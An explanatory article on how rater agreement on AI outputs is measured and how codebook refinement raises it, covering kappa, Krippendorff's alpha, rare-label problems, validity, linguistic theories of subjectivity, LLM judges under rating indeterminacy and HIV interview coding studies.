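# Codebook refinement and rater agreement on AI outputs

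## The claim, the codebook and how agreement is measured

Rater agreement, also called inter-rater reliability, is the degree to which people who judge the same items separately give them the same labels. Researchers have had formulas for it since the 1950s. Many were developed in content analysis, the systematic coding of newspapers, broadcasts and other recorded material. In that field, the people who assign the labels are called coders. Evaluators of artificial intelligence now depend on the same formulas. They ask raters, who may be people or other language models, whether a chatbot's reply is helpful, harmful or overcautious, and use the answers to compare and train models.

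Raters in both content analysis and AI evaluation often disagree at first and agree more once someone has spelled out the task. Content analysts attribute this to better written rules, which they keep in a document called a codebook. It is less clear whether better rules also explain why raters of AI outputs come to agree. If so, much of the disagreement over what counts as "helpful" comes from poorly written rules. But tighter rules may instead raise agreement only by giving raters an easier question to answer.

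### The claim

Raters may disagree about a chatbot's reply when the user's query leaves out facts on which a good answer depends. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Is coffee good for you?" One rater might find a reply about antioxidants and mental alertness helpful, while another, thinking of a relative with high blood pressure, might find it careless. The paper's remedy is to show raters a follow-up question and answer, in which the user confirms having hypertension. Both raters then have the same person in mind and are likely to give a low rating to a reply that never mentions blood pressure.

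Ball (2025), in *CAPE*, a proposal for training language models to meet written requirements, makes the general claim that "properties appearing subjective become objective once context is fixed", which Ball calls contextual objectivity. "Good customer service" is a matter of taste in general, but a particular company can break it down into things a rater can check, such as whether the agent acknowledged the problem before offering a solution and whether it promised a delivery date without looking up availability. Ball says beauty, originality and humour stay subjective even in a fixed context.

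"Context" has two meanings here. In the coffee case it means facts about the case being judged, such as who the user is, what they want and what they said earlier. The customer service list consists almost entirely of criteria, meaning rules about what counts as an instance of the label. Raters can be given either without the other. If two raters know about the high blood pressure but have no definition of "helpful", one may insist on a warning in the first sentence while the other accepts it anywhere. If they are told that a helpful reply names any serious risk to the person asking, but know nothing about that person, they will apply the same rule to different imagined users. Real studies often mix the two. The contextual details that Malaviya and colleagues supply include the user's age and expertise, which are facts, and the length and format the user wants, which work more like criteria.

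This distinction affects how to interpret Ball's evidence, in which five raters judged 500 model outputs under three conditions. Their Fleiss' kappa (a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect) was 0.42 when they were asked "Is this good medical advice?" It was 0.73 when they were asked whether the output recommended only drugs on the hospital's approved list and flagged contraindications, and 0.98 when they ran a small program that encoded the policy and reported its verdict. Ball labels the middle condition "contextualized", but in the published description the raters learn nothing new about any patient. Apart from the existence of an approved list, they gain only a rule. The rule also changes the question, since advice can satisfy it and still get the dose wrong. The 0.98 mostly shows that the raters reported the program's output consistently.

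Agreement also doesn't establish objectivity in Ball's sense, which requires a fact of the matter about the property. Content analysts use the word more modestly. In *Reliability in Content Analysis*, from The Content Analysis Guidebook Online, agreement between coders establishes "the objectivity of the codebook", which is a property of the instructions. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, point out that two observers of an event can share a prejudice and both be wrong. Agreement alone can't show that labels are valid, meaning that they measure the property they are supposed to measure, although persistent disagreement is a bad sign.

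### What a codebook contains and how researchers refine it

Content analysts treat human judgements as measurements. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) describes observers who decide which category a newspaper editorial belongs to, how prominent an attribute is in it, or how often something occurs. Other researchers can check such data only if the rules behind the decisions are written down. The codebook records those rules, usually with one entry per label. MacQueen, McLellan, Kay and Milstein proposed a standard entry with six parts, and the reading notes *Team Based Qualitative Analysis-Macqueen* list those parts. The following invented entry applies them to "overcautious", a label an evaluator might want for chatbot replies.

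| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Code | Overcautious |
| Brief definition | The reply withholds help that it could safely have given. |
| Full definition | The reply refuses, answers only in part or buries the answer in warnings, although the request poses no serious risk to anyone. |
| When to use | The user would have to ask again, or ask elsewhere, to get the information. |
| When not to use | The reply answers in full and adds a short warning. |
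| Example | A user asks how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge, and the reply only recommends consulting a food safety professional. |

AI evaluators have adopted much the same layout, often calling it a rubric. The codebook in *Evaluation Cards* (2026), used to sort recommendations about how to evaluate AI systems, has columns for definitions, inclusion criteria and boundary cases. The label for safety and abuse resistance has a note that it overlaps with security and that coders should decide between the two by intent.

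First drafts rarely survive contact with real material, so researchers refine the codebook in rounds:

1. They draft the entries and draw a sample of items.
2. Two or more coders label the sample separately.
3. The researchers calculate agreement for each label, because an average over many clear labels can hide a vague one.
4. They read the items on which coders differed and look for the cause. It may be a missing rule, an overlap between two entries, an item with too little information in it, or plain carelessness.
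5. They rewrite the entries at fault and return to step 2, preferably with new items, until agreement reaches a level they chose beforehand.

The fourth step takes the most skill. *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (2026) breaks a subjective labelling task into separate criteria and finds most of the instability in a few of them, which supports repairing only those. It also describes an easily missed cause of disagreement, where raters agree on which criteria a text meets but choose different final labels because nobody wrote down which criterion takes precedence when two apply.

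When the rater is a language model, its prompt takes the place of the codebook. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) gives the example of a model that scores people's stated goals as more specific than they are. It suggests adding a counterexample to the prompt, in which a response that only restates the goal, with no concrete plan, gets a zero. Work on AI outputs uses the same process of refinement. *How2Everything* (2026), which had people look for critical failures in step-by-step instructions, began with a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.273 and refined from there. Ball has experts label 500 to 1,000 examples with a draft rubric and sends the rubric back for revision unless kappa exceeds 0.7.

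### Working alone from the written rules

Klaus Krippendorff, after whom the alpha coefficient is named, separates three kinds of reliability in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*. Stability means that a coder who labels the same documents again produces the same labels. Replicability means that different coders, working independently with the same instructions, produce the same labels. Accuracy means that the labels match a trusted standard. Accuracy would be best, but trusted standards are scarce, so content analysts usually test for replicability. Raters of AI replies have the same problem, since no answer key exists for "helpful". Running one language model as a rater five times with the same prompt measures that model's stability, but gives little evidence of whether a different rater would read the rules the same way.

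A test of replicability requires coders who do not talk to each other about the task and who work from identical written instructions "and only these". Their qualifications should be common enough that others could replace them. Krippendorff lists practices that inflate agreement: recruiting close acquaintances or people with a stake in the result, training coders at length without documenting the training, letting them discuss how to interpret the instructions, and settling doubtful cases by consensus. Discussion can lead coders to a shared reading of the instructions that is never written down, an effect known as interpretive convergence.

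Most of these practices are sensible while a codebook is being developed, but researchers go wrong when they report the agreement reached during development as if it were a test result. Artstein and Poesio list adding rules as the data come in among the common violations of Krippendorff's requirements, because the instructions have to be final before the test begins. *Inter-Coder Agreement in Qualitative Coding* similarly distinguishes internal reliability, where only the team that developed the codebook can reproduce the labels, from external reliability, where outsiders can. Agreement that rises during refinement is evidence of internal reliability at most. To show that the written rules produced the agreement, researchers need a frozen codebook, new items and coders who did not help draft it.

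### The formulas

Percent agreement is the number of items on which two raters match, divided by the number of items. It is easy to understand and hard to compare across studies, because raters who guess will sometimes match. Two people choosing at random between two labels agree half the time, and with three labels a third of the time. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

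The denominator is the largest possible improvement over chance agreement, and the numerator is the improvement the raters achieved. Cohen's kappa, which is for two raters, calculates chance agreement from how often each rater used each label. For each label, one multiplies the share of items rater A gave that label by the share rater B gave it, then adds up the products.

Fleiss' kappa handles more than two raters. Observed agreement is the share of matching pairs of judgements, and chance agreement is the sum of the squares of each label's share of all judgements. With two labels, chance agreement is at least 50%. Ball reports 63.2% agreement and the kappa of 0.42, but if 63.2% were the share of matching pairs on a yes-or-no question, kappa could be at most 0.26. The numbers would fit if 63.2% were the share of outputs on which all five raters gave the same answer, but the published table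 does not define agreement.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

For two raters and two labels, Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives a short version:

alpha = 1 − (n − 1) × d / (n₀ × n₁)

Here d is the number of items the raters disagreed on, n₀ and n₁ are the number of times they used each label, and n is the total number of labels, twice the number of items. In Krippendorff's example, two observers judge ten items and disagree on four. They use one label 14 times and the other 6 times, so alpha is 1 − 19 × 4 / (14 × 6), or 0.095, which means their 60 percent agreement is barely better than chance.

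Alpha also handles missing judgements and ordered scales, where a small disagreement should count for less than a large one. Hayes and Krippendorff had five observers rate 40 newspaper articles on how a political challenger came across, from sure loser (0) to likely winner (3). Most disagreements were one step apart. Alpha was 0.76 when calculated for an ordered scale and 0.48 when calculated as if the four ratings were unrelated categories. For numerical scores, many researchers instead report the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the variance between items divided by the total variance, including variance from raters and error.

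Experts disagree about which coefficient to use. Hayes and Krippendorff reject Cohen's kappa for reliability testing. They argue that it estimates chance agreement from how often each rater uses each label, and so doesn't fully penalize systematic disagreement. Artstein and Poesio accept this point for most reliability studies but find that the choice seldom makes much difference. In their 100-item example, Cohen's kappa is 0.348 and Scott's pi, the two-rater measure that Fleiss' kappa extends to more raters, is 0.341.

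### One hundred replies

Suppose two raters read 100 chatbot replies and mark each one as overcautious or not. The table gives three invented outcomes.

| | Both yes | Both no | Split, each way | Percent agreement | Chance agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague rule | 20 | 50 | 15 | 70% | 54.5% | 0.34 |
| Clarified rule | 30 | 60 | 5 | 90% | 54.5% | 0.78 |
| Rare label | 2 | 90 | 4 | 92% | 88.7% | 0.29 |

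Under the vague rule, each rater says yes to 35 replies, including 20 that both raters accept and 15 that only that rater accepts. Chance agreement is therefore 0.35 × 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.65 = 0.545. Observed agreement is 0.70, so kappa is (0.70 − 0.545) / (1 − 0.545) = 0.34, which means the raters achieved about a third of the possible agreement beyond chance.

The researchers read the 30 split cases and find that many are replies that answer in full and add a line of warning. They write the exclusion rule from the sample entry above, and on a second set of 100 replies the splits fall from 30 to 10. Each rater still says yes 35 times, so chance agreement is unchanged and the whole gain in kappa, to 0.78, comes from the drop in splits. Alpha is practically the same as kappa, at 0.34 before the new rule and 0.78 after.

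### Where to draw the line

A kappa of 0.78 is "substantial" on the best-known scale, published by Landis and Koch in 1977, where that label covers 0.61 to 0.80. The range from 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", and anything above 0.80 is "almost perfect". *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* prints this scale beside an adaptation by Altman, in which 0.61 to 0.80 is "good", and cautions that whether a value is good depends on what the judgements are for.

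Content analysts use stricter thresholds. Under their usual convention, which Artstein and Poesio trace to a 1980 textbook by Krippendorff, data are reliable if agreement is above 0.8 and support tentative conclusions if it is between 0.67 and 0.8. Krippendorff later called even 0.8 "a pretty low standard". By this convention, the 0.73 in Ball's middle condition, which Landis and Koch would call "substantial", permits only tentative conclusions, and 0.42 is too low even for those.

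Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, traced the 0.8 cut-off for reliability to a remark that correlations between two hand-coded variables tend to be insignificant when reliability is lower. They doubted that this had any bearing on data for training classifiers, and tested it by corrupting a set of known labels in different ways to simulate coders' errors. When the simulated coders made random mistakes, the classifier learned the true pattern well even at low kappa. When they overused one label, the classifier learned to overuse it too and its test scores overstated its performance, in some cases with kappa above 0.8. The cut-offs are best read as conventions about how cautious to be, since two datasets with the same kappa can differ a great deal in how much harm their disagreements do.

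### Rare labels

In the last row of the table, only a few replies are overcautious. The raters agree on 92 of 100 replies, more than under the clarified rule, but kappa is only 0.29. Each rater answers no 94 times, so they would agree on 88.7% of replies by chance, which leaves little room for agreement beyond chance.

The same thing happens with real data. In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) asked three raters per language whether exam and quiz questions called for culture-specific knowledge. On 100 Danish questions, all three agreed 84% of the time, but Fleiss' kappa was 0.25, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.51. By majority vote, 97 of the 100 questions were culture-specific. The Estonian raters were unanimous on 91%, but their kappa was 0.83, helped by a more even split of 22 to 78. In *BanTMedQA* (2026), a set of medical questions and answers in Bangla,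 two raters agreed on 90.4% of pairs, but chance agreement was 90.5%, so kappa was −0.011.

Switching to alpha does not help. *RedactionBench* (2026) calculated alpha separately for different kinds of text, and it collapsed wherever raters nearly always or nearly never redacted. The paper published the values to demonstrate this failure. A common alternative is Gwet's AC1. For two labels, it sets chance agreement at 2p(1 − p), where p is the average share of one label, so the correction shrinks as a label becomes rarer. AC1 is 0.88 for the Danish questions and 0.91 for the rare-label row above.

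*Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) describes the dispute over which coefficient to believe when two such measures give 0.29 and 0.91 on the same 100 replies. Gwet objects that kappa's chance term treats every rating as though the rater had guessed. Kraemer and colleagues reply that high reliability is hard to achieve when the items are nearly all alike, and that a low coefficient is then correct. Artstein and Poesio side with Kraemer and colleagues, because when one label is rare, kappa is close to the probability that one rater used it given that the other did. Here each rater flagged six replies as overcautious, and only two of these were the same. Although they agreed on 92% of the replies, these raters are not much use for finding overcautious ones, and in AI evaluation the rare label is often the failure one is looking for. The low kappa is misleading,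 however, if the purpose is to certify that most labels in a large dataset are right.

A comparison of agreement before and after a revision can go wrong for the same reason. Suppose the new rule had narrowed "overcautious" so much that it rarely applied, moving the raters from the first row of the table to the third. Percent agreement would have risen from 70% to 92% while kappa fell from 0.34 to 0.29, and the researchers could report success or failure depending on which figure they chose. Readers can tell what happened only if the researchers also publish how often each rater used the label.

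## Theory: which disagreements fixed criteria can remove

A user asks a chatbot how to sharpen a kitchen knife. The reply opens with three sentences about protective gloves and then explains the job fully. One rater marks it overcautious and another doesn't. Perhaps the codebook doesn't cover long warnings before a full answer, so each rater made up a rule. Perhaps the rule is clear, but one rater pictured the user as a line cook and the other pictured a child. One rater may have skimmed the reply and missed the instructions. Or the raters may have different values, and one finds unrequested safety advice patronising while the other thinks preventing an injury is worth some irritation.

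*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, a workshop paper on testing language models, calls a task ambiguous when context is missing and vague when a concept in it, such as "stereotype", is poorly defined.

3:16 AM's *Lonely*, an essay on educational assessment, distinguishes unclear standards from strict vagueness. Markers who have to look for "critical evaluation" may look for counterarguments or for an assessment of the evidence, and an examiner can end that confusion by specifying which one counts. A strictly vague concept has no precise boundary that a better definition could reveal. Codebook writers can still set one, for instance by treating any warning longer than two sentences as excessive. Raters will then agree, but the writers could as easily have set the limit at one sentence or four.

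Slips need a different remedy. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025), a guide to collecting human judgements, recommends practice rounds and short tasks, because tired people make more errors. A longer codebook may even cause slips, since raters have more to remember.

When raters disagree because their values differ, a rule can make their labels agree without changing their views. Someone who likes safety advice can follow the two-sentence rule, mark the knife reply overcautious and still think it was a good reply. Two clinicians who work from different therapeutic frameworks could likewise follow a rule and give a reply about grief the same label, yet still disagree about whether it was good. Whether that counts as success depends on whether the instructions were meant to prescribe one reading or to have raters describe their own. Giving raters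 a fact helps only when their difference in values rests on a factual belief, such as how often people cut themselves while sharpening knives.

Researchers can often find the source of a disagreement by asking the raters about it. A rater who labels the same reply differently a week later probably made a slip the first time. Raters who pictured different users can describe those users. Raters who can apply a proposed rule correctly but think it is a bad rule disagree about values. Kraus and Kroll suggest a small pilot study to check whether clarifying the task would settle a disagreement or whether the task depends on personal judgement.

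### Five explanations for a rise in agreement

If kappa rises from 0.4 to 0.8 after a team revises its codebook, the new rules may be clearer, but the rise could have other causes. The team may have started giving raters facts about the user that they previously had to guess. The raters may have come to judge cases alike after weeks of discussing them. The revision may have replaced the question with an easier one, as when Ball's raters stopped judging whether medical advice was good and instead checked it against a hospital's drug list. The second round may also have used easier items, or a statistic that gives higher values for the same labels.

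Easier items can raise agreement a lot, even when the raters and the rules stay the same. If two raters match on 95% of clear cases and 60% of hard ones, they will match on 77.5% of a sample in which half the cases are hard. If only a fifth are hard, they will match on 88%.

These explanations make different predictions.

| Explanation | New raters, working alone from the written rules | New items | Outside check on validity |
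|---|---|---|---|
| Clearer rules | They agree about as well as the original raters. | The gain persists on similar items. | Labels match the check at least as well as before. |
| Supplied facts | They agree if they get the facts, and less without them. | The gain persists only on items that come with the facts. | Labels come closer to the verdict of the user in question. |
| Coders grown alike | They agree less than the original raters. | The original raters still agree with one another. | There is no reason to expect improvement, and the raters may share a mistake. |
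| Replaced question | They agree about as well as the original raters. | The gain persists. | Labels match the original concept no better than before, or worse. |
| Easier items or a changed statistic | They do no better with the new rules than with the old. | The gain disappears when the items and the statistic match those of the first round. | On comparable items, nothing changes. |

Randomly assigning codebooks in a replicability test can rule out several other explanations for higher agreement at once. Researchers give half of the new raters the old codebook and half the new one, then compare the two groups on the same items with the same statistic. A higher kappa under the new codebook then can't come from discussion among the coders, easier items or a change of formula. If the revision added both criteria and facts about the user, the researchers need four groups, so that some raters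 get only the criteria and some only the facts.

Even this design can't distinguish a codebook that clarifies the original question from one that replaces it with a different question. In both cases, raters who didn't help write the codebook can apply it to new material and agree. Only the outside check in the last column separates the two cases, and such checks are hard to find for a word like "helpful". Researchers could find out whether users went on to solve their problem, or ask a large sample of the people the system serves, but each approach measures something slightly different from what raters usually mean by "helpful".

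### Standards that belong to a community

In *AI working within norms, AI working on norms*, the essayist andreiski makes a good case that "helpful" is not pure opinion. Many tasks that people call subjective have standards, but these are open to revision and are justified by how well they fit together, so people who expect something like the rules of mathematics overlook them. If "helpful" were pure opinion, any rule that raised agreement on it would do so by replacing the question with a different one.

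One of the essay's examples is a pair of arguments that we have free will. The first is that I experience myself as the author of my actions, this experience is undeniable, and therefore free will exists. The second is that even if every event has a physical cause, the freedom we care about is the ability to act on our own reasons without compulsion. Both reach the same conclusion, but andreiski expects most people to judge the second argument better because it answers a specific worry. Philosophers still disagree about free will, and andreiski uses David Chalmers's explanation that any philosophical argument has premises a reasonable person could deny. Disagreement can therefore last indefinitely without being arbitrary.

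Raters with opposite opinions on free will might therefore still agree on which chatbot reply is better argued. A rubric could cover whether the reply states the main worry and whether its conclusion follows from its reasons. These criteria would help raters apply a standard they already share, which is the purpose of refinement. But the essay reports no measurements, and its two arguments are easy to compare because one contains hardly any reasoning.

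Codebook refinement resembles the process in Imre Lakatos's history of Euler's formula for polyhedra (vertices minus edges plus faces equals 2). Mathematicians state the formula and prove it, and then someone finds a counterexample, such as a solid with a hole through it. They look for the hidden assumption that the solid violates and add it to the theorem, changing the definition of "polyhedron" along the way. Coders go through much the same steps when an item fits no entry in the codebook. They also run the same risk, because a theorem with enough exclusions has no counterexamples but is no longer interesting.

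andreiski does not conclude that such tasks are objective. Communities build their standards, bind themselves to them and sometimes change them after argument, as literary critics did when they showed how the canon had excluded women. The essay's word for this is "intersubjective". Raters with a finished rubric work within norms, while the people who write and revise the rubric work on them. This supports a weaker claim than Ball's. Fixed criteria can make a judgement assessable for people who accept the criteria, but another community may have good reasons for different ones, and high agreement among the raters of one rubric is no argument against them.

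### Tall, tasty and salty

Linguists have studied the same question through adjectives. *Two Kinds of Subjectivity* (Kennedy, 2012) starts from three conversations about Roman-style tripe. In each one, Anna makes a statement and Beatrice denies it.

If Anna calls the tripe vegetarian, she is wrong, because it is the stomach lining of an animal. If she says the tripe is next and Beatrice says it isn't, but their menus list different next courses, both can be right, and they aren't really disagreeing. If Anna says the tripe is tasty and Beatrice says it isn't, they seem to contradict each other, yet neither seems to have made a mistake. Philosophers call this faultless disagreement. Raters who imagine different users are like Anna and Beatrice with different menus. They are missing a fact, and telling them who the user is ends the dispute.

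Adjectives such as "tall" and "rich" can also produce faultless disagreement. Anna and Beatrice may know Carla's income to the last cent and compare her with the same population, and still differ over whether she is rich. In Kennedy's analysis, "tall" contains a measurement and a standard:

x is tall if height(x) exceeds the standard for height

People can agree on someone's height and still disagree about whether that person is tall, because they apply different standards. Kennedy's comparative examples don't depend on such a standard. If Anna thinks Carla is taller than David and Beatrice thinks the reverse, one of them is wrong. But Anna and Beatrice can disagree about whether the tripe is tastier than the haggis without either being at fault. That comparison involves no cut-off, so a better cut-off can't resolve the disagreement. Kennedy attributes this remaining subjectivity to qualitative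 assessment.

Many adjectives have both kinds of meaning. "This dish is saltier than that one" can mean that it contains more salt, or that it tastes saltier. Kennedy writes the first as a function of the dish alone and the second as a function of the dish and a judge:

quantity of salt in x

quality of saltiness in x, according to y

If a codebook replaces "salty" with grams of salt per serving, laboratory staff will agree almost perfectly, but they will no longer be judging taste. A dish with less salt can taste saltier. The same substitution can happen with chatbot replies. "Too long" can refer to the word count, which a word limit captures, or to how long the reply feels, and a dull 100-word reply may feel longer than a lively 300-word one.

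For preference labels, raters choose the better of two replies, so they do not have to decide how good is good enough. This should remove disagreement about thresholds but not about quality.

Kennedy notes that naming the judge can make a taste claim factual. "Tasty for Beatrice" is not subjective in the way "tasty" is. Context can do something similar for ratings, because "helpful for this user" refers to a particular person's needs. Raters can then be mistaken about that person, and more information can correct them. But a profile with an age and a diagnosis omits most of the person's tastes, and raters will tend to substitute their own.

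### Which dimensions count, and how much

In the published version, *Two Sources of Subjectivity* (2013), Kennedy looks for a common root of the two kinds of subjectivity. According to Solt's *Multidimensionality, Subjectivity and Scales* (2018), Kennedy suggests calling it dimensional uncertainty. People are unsure which dimensions help set the standard for "tall", and how different judges combine the dimensions of their assessment when they call something "tasty".

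Raters who agree on every criterion can still disagree about which reply is better if they weight the criteria differently. Suppose two raters both give reply A 9 for accuracy and 4 for brevity, and reply B 7 for accuracy and 8 for brevity. A rater who gives accuracy 80% of the weight scores A at 8.0 and B at 7.2, while a rater who weights the two equally scores A at 6.5 and B at 7.5. If a rubric fixes the weights, raters who give the same criterion scores must also agree on the result. The rubric may then clarify what "better" means or replace it with something else, depending on where the weights came from. Weights that favor accuracy reflect a fact about the case if the user asked for accuracy above all, but they impose one person's taste on everyone else if they came from the rubric author's own preference.

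Solt tested which comparisons people regard as factual. Ninety-one native English speakers, recruited online, read short disagreements based on 35 adjectives. In one, for example, the speakers disagreed about which of two shirts was dirtier. For each disagreement, participants chose between "only one can be right" and "it's a matter of opinion". They almost always treated disagreements about "taller", "older" and "more expensive" as factual, and those about "tastier", "more beautiful" and "more fun" as matters of opinion. Many adjectives, including "sharp", "rough", "clean" and "dirty", got mixed answers.

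The mixed group matters most for codebooks. Solt compares a clean shirt with one grass stain to a shirt that is slightly dingy all over. Which is dirtier depends on what the shirt is for and what sort of dirt matters, and a person can be unsure of the answer without disagreeing with anyone. A laundry could settle the question with a rule that nobody would find strange. Solt observes that people can imagine laboratory units for hardness or darkness, but hardly for fun. Many properties in AI rubrics, such as "clear" or "repetitive", look more like "dirty" than "tasty", though Solt didn't test those words. Solt did test "good", "interesting" and "easy", and classed them with "tasty".

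Breaking a property into parts has limits too. It is natural to say that a patient is healthy except for high blood pressure. Solt finds it much harder to list the respects in which a roller coaster is fun, and concludes that much of the meaning of "fun" lies outside the parts people can name. Trained critics may be able to name more parts. A rubric for "engaging" that lists vivid examples and varied sentences will therefore capture only part of what readers respond to, and raters may agree on the listed items without measuring the rest.

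Solt's participants reported how they think about disagreements, and they could be wrong. Wright (2021), in *Alethic pluralism, deflationism and faultless disagreement*, defines a faultless disagreement as a case where one party accepts a claim, another rejects it, and neither has made a substantive mistake or reasoned badly. Wright reports that most theorists have come to reject the idea as incoherent. If the tripe is tasty, for example, whoever denies it seems to have said something false.

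Contextualists hold that Anna means "tasty for Anna" and Beatrice means "tasty for Beatrice". Both are then right, but, as Kennedy points out, this doesn't explain why they seem to disagree. Relativists hold that the two women dispute the same property, but that which things have it depends on the judge. If contextualists are right, two raters who use their own tastes to score "helpful" are answering different questions, and their kappa is low for the same reason it would be if they had read different replies. If relativists are right, the raters are answering the same question, and no further fact about the reply will show that either is wrong. On both views, rewriting the codebook doesn't uncover a correct answer that already existed, so the evaluator has to choose a judge.

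### High agreement and poor validity

Content analysts make a similar distinction. Kraus and Kroll use Potter and Levine-Donnerstein's 1999 division of content into three types. Manifest content is visible on the surface, such as how often the name "Susan" appears in a document. Latent pattern content needs interpretation, but guidelines can define it well. An example is sorting photographs by subject, though some photographs will remain ambiguous. Latent projective content requires coders to draw on their own background and beliefs, for example to recognise sexist or political language.

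Contrary to much codebook advice, Kraus and Kroll conclude that researchers should reduce disagreement in manifest tasks, where it is noise, but record it in projective tasks, where it carries information about the raters. They warn against trying to define vague concepts exhaustively, and would rather rely on concepts that most people understand but can't delimit precisely.

Their own illustration shows that types of content don't correspond neatly to levels of agreement. They imagine people sorting sentences into factual and evaluative religious speech. They expect high agreement that "Easter is a Christian holiday" is factual and that a sentence ranking religions by peacefulness is evaluative, although they call the second sentence the most subjective of their examples. They expect difficulty with a sentence that falls between these two, which expresses pity for some men and ends "Bless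 them!" Even in a highly subjective task, then, many items may be easy. High agreement on a sample doesn't prove that the property is objective, because the sample may contain few borderline cases.

Kraus and Kroll also retell a cautionary case from Potter and Levine-Donnerstein, in which researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, classified television programmes by violence. The researchers focused on getting their coders to agree, and succeeded. But they put *America's Funniest Home Videos*, a show of domestic mishaps, in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a grouping few viewers would agree with.

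Researchers who study "violence" have to turn a loose concept into a definition, the definition into rules for coders, and the rules into labels. Agreement between coders tests only the last step. A definition that covers all physical harm would include a man falling off a trampoline. Coders could easily apply a rule that counts such events consistently, so their agreement would not reveal the error in the definition.

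Agreement can rise while validity falls. In an invented example, two coders sort 100 programmes into violent and non-violent, and researchers compare the coders' labels with the majority opinion of a large sample of viewers.

| | Coders agree with each other | Each coder matches viewers | Errors per coder | Errors in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose question | 76 | 85 | 15 | 3 |
| Counting rule | 98 | 70 | 30 | 29 |

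With the loose question, the coders mostly make mistakes on different programmes, and each mistake that only one of them makes produces a disagreement. Under the counting rule, they make twice as many mistakes, but nearly always on the same programmes. More coders would help with the loose question, because a majority vote tends to cancel separate mistakes, but under the counting rule they would mostly repeat the same mistakes.

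Loose questions are not always better. If the research question is how many injuries children see on television, the home videos belong with the crime series and the viewers' opinion is the wrong check. A hospital that wants only approved drugs recommended has a similar reason to accept Ball's rule. The labels are misleading when researchers write a narrow rule and then report results about the broad concept.

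### When one rater accepts both answers

All the cases so far treat each rater as having one opinion. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, study items for which a single rater would accept more than one answer, which they call rating indeterminacy. For example, a rater may see that a comment is toxic on one reading of the instructions and harmless on another. Most rating tasks are forced-choice, so the rater has to pick one answer and the other is not recorded.

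The model has three parts. Each rater has a response set, which contains every answer the rater considers reasonable. For a yes-or-no question, the set can be yes alone, no alone, or both. Each item has a distribution over these sets, which gives the share of raters who hold each one. A translation matrix gives the probability that a rater with a given set will pick a given answer when forced to choose.

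An evaluator who sees only forced choices can't distinguish a comment for which every rater accepts just one label from a comment for which many raters accept both. Suppose 40% of raters accept only "toxic" for a comment, 30% accept only "not toxic", and 30% accept both and choose between them at random. Half of the raters who accept both choose each label, so 55% of the forced choices are "toxic" and 45% are "not toxic". If the raters could mark every acceptable answer, 70% would include "toxic" and 60% would include "not toxic". For another comment, suppose 55% accept only "toxic" and 45% accept only "not toxic". The forced choices would again split 55 to 45.

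Guerdan and colleagues prove that researchers can recover the response sets from forced choices if and only if the task is fully specified, meaning that every possible response set has its own answer. Researchers can fully specify a yes-or-no question by adding a "maybe" option and telling raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable.

They then examined how this affects the choice of an automated judge, using eight commercial language models and 11 rating tasks on properties such as relevance, factual consistency and toxicity. Each model rated every item ten times under forced choice and ten times when allowed to give several answers. The human data contained only forced choices, so the researchers simulated the human response sets. They varied one number, the probability that someone who had chosen the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one, within the range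 they had measured in the models.

The models differed widely in how they resolved their own indeterminacy. When they judged whether summaries were fluent, this probability ranged from 0.1 for one model to 0.53 for another. Such differences distorted some rankings of the judges. On toxicity, forced-choice agreement with humans ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and Mistral Small second to last. Measured against the simulated response sets, Mistral Small was the best judge, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 30% worse at matching human decisions about which comments to filter out. In the final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, which covers nine models, the largest loss from choosing a judge by forced-choice agreement is 31%. On one task about whether one sentence follows from another, however, choosing by Cohen's kappa gave the same judge as choosing by the measure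 the evaluators cared about.

These results show how much damage indeterminacy could do, but not how common it is among human raters, because nobody asked them which answers they would have accepted. The simulation also assumed that the key probability was the same for every item in a task, which is unlikely if some comments are much more ambiguous than others.

In the model, however, agreement can also rise without any rater changing their mind. Suppose every rater finds both answers reasonable for some comment and picks one at random. Any two of them will agree half the time. If the codebook adds the rule "when in doubt, mark it toxic", they will always agree. A moderation team may want this rule because it would rather remove a harmless comment than leave a toxic one. A researcher estimating how much toxic text a language model produces may not, because the rule raises the estimate. Guerdan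 and colleagues therefore want raters to report every answer they find acceptable, so that whoever uses the ratings can decide how to treat the doubtful cases.

Researchers could also use response sets to test a codebook revision directly. If the new wording made the concept clearer, fewer raters should accept both answers than before, but the number will stay the same if the wording only led them to favor one answer.

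## Before-and-after records of codebook revision

Much of the evidence that codebook refinement works comes from research teams that recorded their own progress. One of the more detailed records, *Reliability in Coding Open-ended Data* (2004) by Hruschka, Schwartz and colleagues, describes three interview studies about HIV in the United States and Zimbabwe.

### Three HIV interview studies

In each study, two coders separately read people's answers to open-ended questions and marked each code as present or absent. Hruschka and colleagues calculated kappa for every code and reported the share of codes that reached a threshold. The coders then reviewed their disagreements, revised the codebook and coded again.

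Agreement was low at first and rose over successive rounds. In the Los Angeles study, 39.0% of codes had a kappa of 0.9 or more in the first round and 82.6% did in the eighth. For one question in Zimbabwe, the share of codes at that level rose from 38.5% to 90.3% over nine rounds.

A threshold of 0.9 is strict, especially in a small study. *Coding In-depth Semistructured Interviews* (Campbell, Quincy and colleagues, 2013) reports that the study that took eight rounds had only 24 interviews. Suppose two coders mark 24 answers and differ on one. If one coder finds the code in 13 answers and the other in 12 of those 13, kappa is 0.92 and the code passes. If one finds it in five answers and the other in four of those five, kappa is 0.86 and the code fails. Some of the codes that failed in the first round may have been close to passing, so a rise of 44 percentage points in the share of codes that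 passed is weak evidence of how far the typical kappa rose.

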